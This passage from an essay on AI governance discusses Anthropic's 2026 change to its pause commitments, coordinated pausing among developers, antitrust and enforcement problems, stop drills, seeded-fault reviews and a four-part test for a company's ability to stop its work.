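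Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The policy similarly argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models.

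Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, liked the new emphasis on public risk reports but told TIME he was concerned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Making a pause depend on a lead is also a problem, because a company is least likely to have a big lead when the race is closest, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners. Reviewers can't easily check how far ahead the company is, though they can check whether the weights are secure.

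Anthropic's argument is still partly right, because a lone pause achieves little if a competitor releases a similar model the next month. In April 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to say that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. It used that freedom in November, when it delayed its next pretraining run. But if a pause is optional, an employee or reviewer has no rule to cite when management would rather continue.

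Other companies' wording varies. METR quotes Microsoft's promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. The quoted promise doesn't mention competitors. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any material change. These requirements make a firm promise more valuable to the public but may also encourage companies to promise less.

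A company that wants to take competitors into account should do so after the safety review. Reviewers would first decide whether the model met the criteria, without considering competitors. If it failed, the chief executive could overrule them because of the competition, but would have to sign the decision and give that reason.

### Pausing together

If companies can't afford to pause alone, they could agree to do it together. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

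1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model passes a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

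The pause would also apply to access to similar models already on sale and to the publication of related research. Unlike a general moratorium, it would start only after a failed test. But the paper doesn't specify which results should count as a failure or which models are similar enough to include. Competitors would argue about both, since a broad definition of "similar" could stop the whole industry.

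| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | Penalties in the contract | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor |
| Law | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett found the shared auditor especially promising for the near term and thought the law should eventually require pauses. METR already studies both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of the third version exists. But METR can't order either company to stop, including because of what it has found at the other.

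Antitrust law is a serious obstacle. European and American law both prohibit agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a promise among competitors to stop making new products looks very much like one. American courts may not accept public safety as a defense. The companies could reduce the risk by making separate promises to an auditor and by never discussing prices, output or each other's plans. Alaga and Schuett offer these as possibilities rather than legal advice, and point out that governments have granted exemptions in other industries. An exemption or a law would be much safer than relying on a court to approve these arrangements.

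Enforcement is difficult too, since a developer with a very profitable model might break the contract and pay damages. Penalties tied to revenue would help, and cloud providers could refuse to supply computing power during a pause.

Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading company might report a false alarm to hold back its rivals, or one that had fallen behind might choose an auditor likely to trigger a pause. If developers keep improving their methods during a pause, capability could jump when it ends. The restart review should therefore cover both the stopped model and what the company learned during the pause.

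The supervision contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose can't be used to stop projects until enough companies have signed, so signing early is fairly safe. But a lot depends on how many companies are enough. Suppose five companies have 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the computing power used for frontier models. If all five must sign, the smallest can block the agreement. If any three are enough, the three smallest could bind themselves while the two largest, with 60% of the computing power, carry on. Requiring signatories to have at least 60% of the computing power between them avoids both problems. If the largest company refuses, the other four still have 65%, though they would have to accept that the largest could keep going.

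The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a rule like this. It could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, which had produced 36%, withdrew, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which did not ratify it until late 2004.

### Stop drills and planted faults

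A company can test whether its reviews work by running a *stop drill*, without waiting for an agreement or a disaster. An independent observer triggers a realistic alert without warning and times each step as staff halt real work. The observer might choose an evening when the chief executive is on a plane. She might also start a harmless extra job that isn't on the company's list, to see how long staff take to find it.

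Suppose the engineer on duty understands the alert after 20 minutes, spends 50 minutes looking for a manager who will approve a halt, and then stops every listed job in ten. The extra, unlisted job runs for another three hours, so the full stop takes four hours and 20 minutes. This company should keep a better list of jobs and let the engineer order a halt. If the drill freezes 10,000 chips for that long, at $2.50 an hour each, it costs about $108,000. A shorter drill on fewer chips would reveal most of the same problems.

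Somebody can test whether reviewers would notice a bad safety case by giving them one with *seeded faults*, meaning mistakes planted on purpose. A drill doesn't show this. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 of the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers a scientific paper with nine major errors planted in it. On average, reviewers found fewer than three, and training helped only slightly.

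A seeded AI review could include faults such as these:

- The results come from an older checkpoint than the one under review.
- The team has left out two failed test runs.
- The model misses a limit by one point, and the summary describes this as "broadly in line".
- The sandbox test did not include the tools that staff will use.

Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. One person outside the team keeps a sealed list of the faults and reveals it before anybody acts on the decision.

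The results also help estimate how many real faults the reviewers missed. If they find six of ten planted faults, and also nine real ones, they have probably found about 60% of the real ones. That suggests 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 in total, with six still hidden. The estimate is rough because, with only ten planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the total between about 10 and 34. It also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. The observer should record the verdict as well, because finding eight faults and still approving the model is a worse failure than missing some.

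Neither test shows what happens when a refusal would mean giving up a launch, so an outsider has to look at real decisions. The company should log every override, with the criterion the project failed, the person who allowed it to continue, the reason and an expiry date. A second override of the same criterion should go to the board, which can enforce the criterion or openly change it. Under this rule, NASA's managers would have had to justify the shuttle's seals to someone else well before the sixth waiver.

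The company should also count decisions that changed after a challenge, but only if someone objected in writing before the decision and the team then altered the model's access, safeguards, timing or scope. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that companies may log objections only after a decision, which makes it look as though dissent was heard even though it could no longer affect the outcome.

### A four-part test

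Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any company claiming somebody can stop its work should be able to give four things: a named owner for the decision, the date when the arrangement took or will take effect, a number that somebody else can check, and an example of a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. If it has done neither, it can admit that instead.

An invented review record might read, "On 4 May the Deployment Board considered all relevant evidence and approved Model K for internal use. The company held 12 reviews this year and stopped three projects. It can halt any model within minutes."

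| Part | The original record | Result | A better entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The Deployment Board | Fails | Anna Berg, head of deployment, approved the model. Two engineers objected |
| Date | The meeting was on 4 May | Fails, because it doesn't show when the power to refuse began | Berg has had the power to refuse since 1 February. This approval expires on 4 August |
| Number | 12 reviews and three stops | Passes, but is not very informative | 12 reviews, seven with written challenges, four changed as a result, one override |
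| Stop used or tested | "Within minutes" | Fails | A drill on 12 March, watched by an outside evaluator, took four hours and 20 minutes |

The original fails the test because it doesn't have all four required parts. The better version makes the company look slower and more divided, but an outsider could check it. The objectors' names should go only to the supervisor, so that a junior engineer can disagree without being punished for it later.

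The number of stops is weak evidence that a board is strict. A board that stopped three projects in a year could have stopped three small ones that nobody cared about and approved every important one. Frequent stops can also mean that teams bring badly prepared work to the gate. The timing of stops matters too. The trade magazine NED describes a 1997 study of the telephone industry by Ogawa and Ketner, in which the best fifth of companies cancelled the same share of projects as the rest, but did so early. The others cancelled nearly 20% of their projects after the detailed design and engineering.

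A year without stops is just as hard to interpret. If one project in 20 deserves a stop, a perfect board has about a 54% chance of finding nothing to stop in 12 reviews. A board that approves everything would also stop nothing. An observer could use a seeded review to tell the two boards apart, because the observer would know which projects should fail.

The number of changed decisions is a better measure, but a team can inflate it by leaving in a few obvious mistakes for reviewers to correct. An outside evaluator should pick some changed decisions at random and read the team's earlier drafts. If the drafts show that the team had planned a change before anyone objected, that change shouldn't count.
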